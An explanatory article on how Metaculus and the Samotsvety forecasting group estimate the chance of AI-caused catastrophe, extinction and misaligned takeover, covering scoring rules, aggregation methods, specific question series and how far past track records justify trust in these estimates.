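# Forecasting AI catastrophe on Metaculus and at Samotsvety: the estimates and the limits of scoring them

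## How Metaculus and Samotsvety produce forecasts, and how forecasts are scored

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where anyone with an account can estimate how likely a future event is. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015. Its questions cover elections, epidemics, economic figures and whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters, has published estimates for similar outcomes. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland founded it as a team on a competition site now called INFER, where they finished first in 2020 and 2021, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. According to Samotsvety (2022), they then invited people with strong records on other forecasting sites and some strong forecasters they knew socially.

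Metaculus and Samotsvety earned their reputations by forecasting well on questions whose answers are now known. Nobody yet knows the answers to the questions about AI catastrophe, so it helps to understand how ordinary forecasts are scored.

Metaculus asks forecasters for probabilities directly and combines them itself. For this reason it does not consider itself a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in real or play currency and the price serves as the forecast. Metaculus forecasters stake no money, but they can win prizes. The 2026 contest that Metaculus runs with the blog Astral Codex Ten has a prize pool of $10,000.

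### One question, from draft to resolution

Any Metaculus user can propose a question, and moderators choose among the proposals and edit the wording. One yes-or-no question on the site was "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" The most important part of a question is its resolution criteria, the written conditions that define what counts as Yes or No. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, and they override the background text on the page if the two conflict.

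Forecasters use a slider to set a probability, which they can change at any time while the question is open. Metaculus hides the combined forecast for an initial period so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones. A forecast stands until the forecaster changes or withdraws it, or until it expires, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime. That is about five weeks for a one-year question but eight years for an eighty-year question, so the combined forecast on a very long AI question can include forecasts made several generations of AI systems ago.

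Resolution is the official decision on how a question turned out. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve questions, and they have two ways to close one without scoring anyone. They resolve it as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear. They did this with a question about whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022, because some had clearly entered, probably more than 100, but there was no good evidence to settle the count. They annul a question when the facts are clear but the question is faulty, or when one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Metaculus's example of a faulty question is "When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?", which didn't clearly define ignition.

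Metaculus also annuls conditional questions when their condition isn't met. For example, it can ask both "If it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?" and "If it does not rain today, will it rain tomorrow?" If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the second question, and forecasts on it don't affect anyone's score. This matters for AI risk because forecasters often give probabilities that assume advanced AI arrives or that no other disaster comes first.

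A yes-or-no question also needs a practical way to establish either answer. One question asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A news report could have settled a Yes, but establishing a No would have taken exhaustive research. If administrators resolved such questions Yes whenever a report turned up and annulled them otherwise, forecasters who noticed the pattern would raise their forecasts, since a high forecast would either prove right or go unscored. Metaculus's policy is therefore to annul such questions even if the event happens. Extinction questions have the opposite problem, since nobody would be left to record a Yes.

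### How many forecasts become one

The community prediction that Metaculus displays on a question is a weighted median of users' forecasts, the value with half of the total weight on either side. Metaculus counts only each forecaster's latest standing forecast, ranks these by age and gives newer ones more weight. It excludes bots' forecasts by default.

Metaculus uses an example with three forecasters to show the basic behaviour of its community prediction. Alex predicts 80% and Bailey 60%, and Cedar joins a day later with 20%. The median of the three is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the community prediction moves to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts, although neither Alex nor Cedar predicted 50%.

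A median resists cranks and typing errors, because making an extreme forecast more extreme doesn't change it. But it can also hide wide disagreement. Suppose five people put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 1%, 2%, 30% and 60%. The median is 2%, the same as if all five had said 2%, while the mean is about 19%. *Metaculus and medians* similarly complains that the median obscures the upper tail and the outlying forecasters who would stand by their numbers. A reply there points out that a mean can mislead too. On the date when weakly general AI arrives, for instance, a few forecasts of the very far future could move the average by centuries. That seems right for dates. The complaint is stronger for a small probability of a very large loss, since a person deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know whether the forecasters behind a 2% median agree.

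Community predictions on related questions may also be inconsistent with each other, because different people answer each question. In the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a reader compared several predictions and concluded that Metaculus users assigned little probability to a catastrophe from an unknown source. Someone replied advising against that inference for this reason.

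Until November 2024 Metaculus maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records and adjusted their numbers for calibration. It was only slightly more accurate than the community prediction. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 and the community prediction 0.108. A comparison over all questions, in the discussion of *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, gives scores of 0.122 and 0.127. According to the same discussion, the difference can be significant in some categories, including AI, so an old AI forecast labelled "Metaculus Prediction" cannot be used in place of a community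 prediction on the same question.

### From outcome to score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, awarding the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, can reward forecasters for stating a probability they know is wrong. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with the question of whether a fair die will land on a six. The true chance is one in six, about 17%. Someone who says 17% scores 0.17 if the die lands on a six and 0.83 if it doesn't, which averages 0.72. Someone who says 5% averages 0.80.

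Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state their true belief. Metaculus builds all its scores on one such rule, the log score:

$$\text{log score} = \ln P(\text{outcome})$$

Here $P(\text{outcome})$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. A certain and correct forecast scores 0, and every other forecast scores below 0. On the die question the two rules give these averages:

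| Stated chance of a six | Average under the obvious rule | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | -0.54 |
| 17% | 0.72 | -0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | -0.51 |

(Without intermediate rounding, the last figure is -0.50, and the order stays the same.) The person who says 5% scores slightly better than the honest forecaster on the five faces without a six, but much worse when the six comes up, with -3.00 against -1.77. The result holds for any event. If the true chance is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected log score is $q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope, $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = q$, and the expected score falls on both sides of that point.

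Scores that are nearly always negative confuse people, so Metaculus rescales them. For a yes-or-no question the Baseline score is

$$100 \times (\log_2 P(\text{outcome}) + 1)$$

which gives 0 to a forecast of 50% and 100 to a perfect one. By today's rules, a forecaster who held 20% on the unemployment question from its opening to its scheduled close would have given 80% to No and earned +68. A forecaster who held 80% would have scored -132.

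Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, which keeps the Baseline score between -897 and +99.9. Without these limits, a forecast of 0% on something that then happened would receive an infinite penalty. The limits also mean that a forecaster who thinks a rare disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening has to enter 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

The unemployment question could end early, because a single figure below 5% was enough to settle it. Metaculus averages each score over the whole scheduled life of a question, counting zero for any time after an early resolution. The zeros remove an incentive to exaggerate the chance of early resolution, though they can look unfair to people who were right. Metaculus gives the example of an employee, Alex, who sees a 20% chance of losing the job at a review this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the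 year. Alex's honest forecasts are 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the averaging stopped at resolution, Alex would do better to say 99% this week, with an expected score of +68 against +36 for the honest forecasts. With the zeros included, the honest forecasts have the higher expected score, +56 against +48.

A separate Peer score compares forecasters with one another. It is 100 times the difference between a person's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero. Metaculus introduced both scores in late 2023 to replace an older points system, and gave each a leaderboard. The Baseline leaderboard adds up scores, which favours people who answer many questions. The Peer leaderboard averages them, so people who research a few questions deeply can also rank well. In Samotsvety's 2022 post, Lifland had given little weight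 to Metaculus on AI, mainly because its incentives favoured quick forecasts on a great many questions. He guessed that under a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The Peer leaderboard partly addresses his complaint, though the Baseline leaderboard still rewards answering many questions.

The core scoring rules did not change in 2026. The August 2026 text of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* has the same log score, Baseline score and probability limits as the 2024 version. One listed figure, the highest possible Peer score on a yes-or-no question, changed from 996 to 691. The natural logarithm gives 691 across the permitted range, so this looks like a correction rather than a new rule. The last notable changes to aggregation were the end of the Metaculus Prediction in 2024 and an update to the automatic lapsing of forecasts that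 Metaculus announced in June 2025.

### What a track record shows

A track record is a forecaster's scores over many resolved questions. Among other things, it shows calibration, meaning that events a forecaster puts at 80% happen about 80% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without giving any information about individual questions. According to a 2025 Metaculus report, about 70% of the questions on the site's main feed resolve No, so a person who answered 30% to every yes-or-no question there could be well calibrated.

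A useful record has to show how accurate a forecaster was relative to others who faced the same questions. Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions don't allow that comparison. For example, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 if half the events happen, while one who always says 10% gets a better score, 0.09, if a tenth of them happen, despite having no more insight.

The community prediction does well on the relative measure, with an average Peer score of 12.9 and a top-ten rank on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. Some of that performance may come from using more recent forecasts. One commenter on *Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best* suggested that the extra weight on recent forecasts could explain the crowd's whole advantage over the best individuals, whose forecasts are often out of date.

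It takes a surprising number of questions to detect a difference in skill between two forecasters. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, against rivals whose forecasts contained random errors. All the questions were independent, which real ones seldom are. With 50 questions, the worst rival beat the perfect forecaster about 8% of the time, and a rival with half as much noise, off by 6.5 percentage points on average, won about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test identified the better forecaster less than half the time. A reader objected that if 100 questions cannot separate two forecasters, the difference may be too small to matter. The reply was that a consistent error of ten points matters, and that even an error of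 that size is hard to detect with the usual tests.

A score on one question shows far less about a forecaster's accuracy than an average over many. Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%, and it happens. A forecaster who said 99% gets a Baseline score of +99, while one who said 80% gets only +68. Over many such events, however, forecasts of 99% average -34 and forecasts of 80% average +28.

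## Metaculus questions on AI-caused catastrophe and extinction

Metaculus users have been estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe since October 2018. That month Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded the research organisation Epoch AI, began posting a series of questions called Ragnarök. The series covers AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change and several other dangers. No single question asks for the overall chance of near-extinction from AI, so anyone who wants that number has to multiply the answers to three questions.

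### From catastrophe to near-extinction

The series starts with a 2018 question by Besiroglu on whether the world population will fall by at least 10% within any five-year period up to 2100. A fall of that size counts as a global catastrophe, whatever its cause. The community prediction was 35% in both August and November 2025. In August, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 10% to 60%.

Another question is whether AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe happens. According to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, an early-2025 post on the forum LessWrong that surveys such forecasts, the criterion is that the catastrophe must come mainly from the use of one or more AI systems. The question's title calls this an AI "failure-mode", but the criterion seems to cover an AI weapon that worked as its owners intended. In June 2026, Metaculus users put the chance at 25%.

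The remaining question is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by at least 95%. In this series, a reduction that large within 25 years counts as near-extinction. The community prediction in June 2026 was 30%.

Multiplying 35% by 25% gives 8.75% for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100. Multiplying again by 30% gives about 2.6% for near-extinction. Earlier readings give quite different results:

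| Date | Global catastrophe by 2100 | AI as the cause, if one occurs | Near-extinction, if AI causes one | Near-extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 6.6% |
| Latest (November 2025 for catastrophe, June 2026 for the rest) | 35% | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |

The estimate fell by about two-thirds in under two years, although forecasters came to think a global catastrophe slightly more likely. Most of the fall came from the near-extinction question, whose median dropped from 68% in October 2024 to 22% in August 2025. Besiroglu's *Ragnarök Question Series* page also showed a mean of 60% for that question in October 2024. With the latest figures for the other two questions, a median of 68% would give about 6% for near-extinction from AI, and 22% would give 1.9%.

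The median can swing this much because forecasters disagree so widely. In early 2025 the middle half of forecasts on near-extinction ranged from 15% to 87.5%. When many forecasts are near the top of the scale and many near the bottom, a few new ones can move the median a long way. The question had 226 forecasters in October 2024 and 329 in June 2026, so newcomers could have caused much of the drop even if no one changed their mind.

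Multiplying medians also has a problem of its own, which is that the result may not match anyone's view. Suppose three people answer all three questions:

| | Catastrophe | AI as the cause | Near-extinction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 5% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Ben | 30% | 60% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Caro | 10% | 30% | 90% | 2.7% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 50% | 4.5% |

The medians imply a 4.5% chance of near-extinction from AI, which is higher than any of the three believes.

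The predictions about causes aren't fully consistent either. At one point the community predictions for seven possible causes of a global catastrophe added up to 132%, with AI at 34%. If each catastrophe has one main cause, the predictions should add up to about 100%. Scaling them down in proportion would put AI at 26%.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026, using almost the same definition of a catastrophe as Metaculus. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The 8.75% from Metaculus is close to the rapid-progress figure because two differences cancel out. In that scenario, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at only 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI, while Metaculus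 users think a catastrophe is more than twice as likely and attribute a quarter of the risk to AI.

### The older, skill-weighted figures

Besiroglu's summaries of the series used the Metaculus Prediction, the discontinued skill-weighted aggregate. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the aggregate forecast of an AI catastrophe this century rose from 3.06% to 6.16%, and the forecast of near-extinction from AI rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. Forecasters had come to think an AI catastrophe about twice as likely, but the implied chance that one would lead to near-extinction hardly changed, going from 51% to 55% (the near-extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast).

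AI stood out from the other dangers mainly in how deadly forecasters expected it to be. In September 2023 they gave nuclear war a 2.86% chance of causing a global catastrophe, almost half the figure for AI, but only a 0.06% chance of causing near-extinction.

The weighted figures could be far below the unweighted ones. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, the blogger Michael Dickens (2025) cited a 12.16% chance of near-extinction from the community predictions in the series and 3.66% from the Metaculus Prediction. Estimates based on the same forecasters' answers to the same questions can therefore differ more than threefold, depending on how Metaculus combines those answers.

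### Do the forecasts contradict each other?

Far more people have answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which the user jzima posted in 2017. In November 2025, it had about 1,700 forecasters and a community prediction of 1%. Dickens, who cited an earlier figure of 0.3%, thought the forecasts for this question and the Ragnarök series seemed to contradict each other.

A commenter called skmmcj replied that near-extinction and extinction are different events. A loss of 95% of the population would leave about 400 million people alive. At the time, the community gave a 35% chance of a global catastrophe and a 10% chance of near-extinction if a catastrophe of any kind occurred, which implies a 3.5% chance of near-extinction. The extinction question was then at 0.5%. The two figures are compatible if about one in seven near-extinctions ends in extinction.

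Metaculus has a question on almost exactly this step, whether extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100. The median in November 2025 was 22%. Multiplying the 2.6% for near-extinction from AI by 22% gives about 0.6% for extinction, and doing the same with skmmcj's 3.5% for all causes gives about 0.8%. Both are below 1%, so the gap that Dickens noticed is not by itself a contradiction.

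The evidence for this agreement is weak, though. Only 44 people had answered the question behind the 22%, and it covers a population collapse from any cause. Survivors of a nuclear war might recover, while AI systems that had killed 95% of humanity might go on to kill the rest. If AI-caused near-extinction led to extinction half the time, AI alone would account for 1.3%, which is more than the 1% for all causes, including engineered pandemics.

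A more direct comparison makes Metaculus's forecasts look less consistent. lbiii (2024) skipped the intermediate steps in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, and 76 forecasters put the chance at 2% in October 2025. That is twice the forecast chance of extinction from any cause. Both figures can be right only if some people are still alive in 2100 in at least half the cases where AI cuts the population below 5,000. *Probability of AI caused disaster* cites a meta-analysis with a median minimum viable population of 4,169 across many species, and adds that survivors might avoid inbreeding by altering their DNA. That seems a lot to expect after such a collapse.

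A likelier explanation is that different people answered the two questions. Some of the 1,700 forecasters may also have forecast low because nobody can lose points after an extinction. The estimates differ by only one percentage point, but 2% is twice the risk of 1%, which matters to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

### Risk after the arrival of AGI

Other questions concern the chance of disaster once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They take its arrival date from a Metaculus question about the first "general AI system", which must pass several tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assembling a complicated model car from instructions. In June 2026 the median forecast for that date was February 2033, with the middle half of the probability between March 2029 and June 2041.

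The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2% in October 2024, when it had 70 forecasters. Nine people at 99% and 61 at 1% would produce almost the same median and mean, so the low median was compatible with a sizeable minority who thought extinction very likely. The median was 7% in early 2025 and 2% in October 2025, when 142 people had answered.

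Metaculus users gave much higher numbers when the question was about existential risk. Dickens defines an existential catastrophe as an event that kills all humans or permanently curtails civilisation's potential, so it could include a misaligned AI takeover that left most people alive. A Metaculus question from 2022 asks how this risk varies with the date when AGI arrives, and the answers fall as the date gets later:

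| AGI arrives in | Existential risk |
|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% |

These are the Metaculus community's forecasts. In early 2025 its forecasts were similar for the two nearer periods, at 50% and 29%, and lower for the later periods, at 12% and 8%. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey explained such a pattern by saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

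Combining the table with the forecast for AGI's arrival gives an overall existential risk from AGI of about 30%, more than ten times the Ragnarök figure for near-extinction from AI. The forecast puts about a quarter of the probability before March 2029, half between then and June 2041, and a quarter later. The risks if AGI arrives in those periods are 50%, 28% and 15%.

Timing explains part of the difference between this 30% and the 2% for extinction within five years of AGI. If AI causes human extinction before 2300, Metaculus users expect the last person to die around 2046, well over five years after their median date for AGI. But timing explains little of the difference between the 30% and the Ragnarök series, which runs to 2100. For both to be right, roughly nine in ten existential catastrophes from AGI would have to leave more than 5% of humanity alive. Some forecasters may believe that,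 since an AI takeover need not involve mass killing. It seems more likely that the question about existential risk attracted people who were already worried. In *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, Besiroglu warned of this bias in his own series, because people who worry about global catastrophes are more likely to make forecasts and keep them up to date.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

None of these forecasts has a score yet, but Metaculus has resolved many other questions about AI. Metaculus (2023) examined 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, on subjects such as AI capabilities, company funding, export bans and new laws. On the yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction had 0.182. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

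Metaculus published the study partly to rebut a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance". That claim relied on a score of 0.237 from a small subset of the questions. In a Metaculus simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the result is compatible with good calibration.

But 50% is an easy baseline to beat. If 70% of these AI questions resolved No, as on Metaculus's main feed, someone who always answered 30% would have scored 0.21, almost as well as the community. The Metaculus Prediction did better, at 0.182, which gives some reason to take its lower catastrophe figures seriously, though 64 questions are too few to be conclusive.

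The numerical forecasts were better. To score these, Metaculus averaged the Brier score over every possible cut-off, such as whether a system will arrive before 2027, before 2028 and so on. The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for someone who spread their probability evenly over the whole range. Here the Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the community, at 0.103. In the discussion of the study, its lead author said the community had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst.

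Metaculus cautioned that a good record across all these subjects doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question. Besiroglu was more pessimistic about long-range forecasts, and saw little evidence that skill at forecasting events months or a few years away carries over to events decades away. He still thought that combining the predictions of hundreds of good forecasters was probably one of the best cheap methods.

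Questions about serious harm from AI have resolved since then, but they are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because very different low forecasts score almost the same when the answer is No. In 2023 the users dschwarz and will_aldred asked whether, before 2025, people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster that cost a G20 country more than $1 billion. The final community prediction was 0.5%. Another Metaculus question from 2023, with the same deadline, was about a major cyberattack or piece of malware that made important use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It ended at 0.4%. Both questions resolved No. Someone who forecast 0.5% throughout would get a Baseline score of about +99 on such a question, and someone who forecast 5% would get +93.

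### AI malfunctions before 2032

Two open questions should provide a better test, because they have a near deadline and forecasters think a Yes quite possible. They ask whether an AI malfunction will cause a disaster of a given size before 2032. In October 2025 Metaculus users gave these chances:

| Size of disaster | Chance before 2032 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | 80% | 141 |
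| At least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | 40% | 41 |

The AI system must behave unexpectedly. A disaster doesn't count if someone ordered an AI to cause it or if it resulted from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. Administrators may find this hard to judge, since accident investigators often find both a fault in the machine and a person who should have caught it.

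The forecast for the larger disaster had risen from 25% a year earlier, when a forecaster quoted it in Samotsvety (2024). It is high compared with the Forecasting Research Institute's results. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. This is a lower threshold, and the event didn't have to involve a malfunction. The institute's experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, both put the chance by 2031 at no more than 25%.

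## Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts on AI risk

Samotsvety's forecasters have been much more worried about AI than Metaculus users. In September 2022, eleven of them put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, meaning that AI systems with aims their makers didn't intend would gain control at humanity's expense. A reader pointed out that the figure in Metaculus's Ragnarök series was 2% to 2.5% at the time. Some of the gap exists because the questions differ, since a takeover could leave most people alive. The rest raises the question of how far to trust a small group that earned its reputation forecasting other subjects.

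### The group's record

Samotsvety's best-known results come from INFER, then called CSET-Foretell. The site ranked teams by a relative Brier score, on which lower is better:

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | -0.912 | -0.062 |
| 2021 | -3.259 | -0.889 |

A score of -3.259 must be a total over many questions, because average Brier scores can't differ by that much. The margin probably reflects both the number of questions the team answered and its accuracy. Members have also done well individually on the public site Good Judgment Open, where their Brier scores were 18% to 37% below the medians that Samotsvety lists for comparison. The blogger Scott Alexander concluded that if tournaments exist to find out whom to trust, they have shown that Samotsvety should be trusted.

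Most of the questions behind this record were about geopolitics and technology and resolved within 12 months.

### Five questions about AI

Lifland published Samotsvety's AI forecasts on 9 September 2022. He had mentioned the group's views in a review of *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, and a reader, Peter Wildeford, asked for the numbers on AI takeover and transformative AI. The FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, separately asked for forecasts on three questions. Samotsvety published only the numbers because the forecasters had no time to write up their reasons.

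| Question | All 11 forecasters | 5 forecasters from outside effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before APS-AI | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before it | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
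| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

Carlsmith's report uses the term APS-AI for AI that has advanced capabilities, makes plans and understands its strategic situation. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The FTX Foundation defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world about as much as such AI would.

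The 25% and the 38% measure different things. The 25% accounts for the possibility that advanced AI won't arrive this century, while the 38% is conditional on AGI by 2070. The 38% also covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including any caused by misuse, and has no deadline.

The two estimates are roughly compatible. Samotsvety's chance of AGI by 2070 should lie between its 32% for the next 20 years and its 73% for 2100. Multiplying each by 38% gives 12% and 28%. These figures exclude any risk from AGI that arrives after 2070.

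Lifland worried about in-group bias, so he calculated separate figures for five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined Samotsvety. Several became more involved afterwards. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider AI a grave danger. The five forecasters thought AGI and transformative AI slightly more likely by 2100 than the whole group did, but gave much lower chances of disaster.

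### Turning eleven forecasts into one

To combine the answers to each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of odds of the rest. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 25% becomes 0.33. If $n$ forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ remain, the combined odds are

$$O = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

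and the combined probability is $O/(1+O)$. With eleven forecasters, nine forecasts count. With five, only three do, so the 14% and the 23% each depend on three people's answers.

Samotsvety didn't publish the individual forecasts from 2022, but it did publish some in October 2024. Seven members estimated the chance that various dangers, from pandemics to an alien invasion, would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. Six of them gave a forecast for AI:

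| Forecast | Odds | Natural logarithm of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | -4.60 |
| 2% | 0.020 | -3.89 |
| 10% | 0.111 | -2.20 |
| 16% | 0.190 | -1.66 |
| 35% | 0.538 | -0.62 |
| 40% | 0.667 | -0.41 |

The logarithms average -2.23, which corresponds to odds of 0.108 and a probability of 9.7%, the figure that Samotsvety reported. Other methods give higher numbers. The arithmetic mean of the six forecasts is 17.3% and the median is 13%. Lifland's method from 2022, which first drops the 1% and 40% forecasts, gives 11.0%.

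The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low forecasts. If the forecaster who gave 1% had given 0.1%, it would have fallen from 9.7% to 6.8%, while the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 17.3% to 17.2%. Dropping the extremes before taking the geometric mean removes this sensitivity, and the result is 11.0% either way.

Taking the geometric mean of odds also has the advantage that the resulting chances of such a disaster happening and not happening always add up to 100%. The geometric means of the six forecasters' probabilities are 8.7% for it happening and 81.2% for it not happening, which add up to only 89.9%.

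The forecasters' comments show how they reached such different numbers. One gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't. Together these give 40%, the highest of the six forecasts. That person counted wars fought with AI, though a forecaster questioned in another comment whether such wars belonged in the AI category. Someone else wavered between 0.2% and 20% and suggested taking the geometric mean, which is 2%.

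Forecasts of a takeover varied even more. The 2022 forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%, a difference of about 350 times in odds. When asked about this, Lifland said that wide ranges are common on such hard questions, and that a narrow one would have made him worry that forecasters were copying each other. His own forecast was 35%, but he could imagine ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought.

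### Why Lifland trusted the group

Lifland also ranked the sources he would defer to on AI risk. His first choice was people with good judgement who had spent a great deal of time on the subject, and he named Carlsmith and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Samotsvety's aggregates came next, followed by superforecasters' aggregates and then AI experts with good judgement who hadn't spent long forecasting AI risk. He was least sure where to place these experts. He gave little weight to anything else, including surveys of AI researchers, whose answers he considered incoherent.

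The ranking isn't clear evidence for a figure as high as 25%. Carlsmith had put the risk at about 5% by 2070 in his report, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Lifland distrusted Metaculus because of its incentives and because anyone can open an account, whereas Samotsvety selects people with strong records. But selection alone may not help much. When a Metaculus employee compared the site's 5 to 30 highest-rated forecasters with its whole crowd, the small groups almost always did worse on average. Those forecasters hadn't worked together, while Samotsvety's discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. Some of Samotsvety's forecasters had only skimmed the report or watched a presentation, and about five of the group had some expertise in AI.

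Readers were more sceptical of the claim that Samotsvety was better than superforecasters. Lifland answered that its three founders had beaten at least a few superforecasters on INFER. He also cited two superforecaster mistakes that he had noticed in advance. They had put the chance that Russia would not invade Ukraine at 84%, when he said 55%, and they had underestimated a wave of COVID-19 cases. A commenter on Samotsvety's post objected that anyone can find such mistakes in even an elite group's record by looking for them afterwards, and wanted a comparison on questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed that this would be better, but said that superforecasters keep most of their predictions private. He had other evidence but wasn't sure he could share it, and he accepted that what he had shared might not justify high confidence.

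Sempere, another of the eleven forecasters, considered the risk important but had doubts about the arguments that it was high. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) explains why estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy. One reason was that people may discover and spread arguments for danger more readily than arguments against it. Reading Carlsmith's report together doesn't protect a group from this problem, and could make it worse.

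### Superforecasters gave much lower numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, so its forecasts date from almost the same time as Samotsvety's. It had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. For questions beyond 2030, the institute rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported these medians:

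| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The last two rows come from a post-tournament survey that used the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI. They are the closest match to Samotsvety's 38% for an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' median was only 3%, even for extinction from any cause by 2200. An existential catastrophe can leave survivors, but that explains the whole difference only if more than nine in ten such catastrophes would leave people alive in 2200.

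Superforecasters and Samotsvety also disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, though they gave similar odds that it would arrive by 2100. According to Hadshar and the institute, superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would do so by 2100. In January 2023 Samotsvety, using a different definition of AGI, gave a 31% chance that it would arrive by 2030 and an 81% chance by 2100.

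Both groups consisted largely of people who had forecast well on short-range questions, and a few Samotsvety members were superforecasters themselves. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Sempere treated the contrast between the groups as a warning that picking a different set of good short-range forecasters can produce a very different estimate of AI risk.

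### Does short-range skill carry over?

The tournament's forecasts can now be partly tested, because 38 of its 172 questions have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers four measures of AI progress. Three were tests for language models, and the fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across all four measures, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%.

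This is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, since several of their arguments depended on slow progress. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 by a factor of about 30, so they did not expect every technology to advance slowly.

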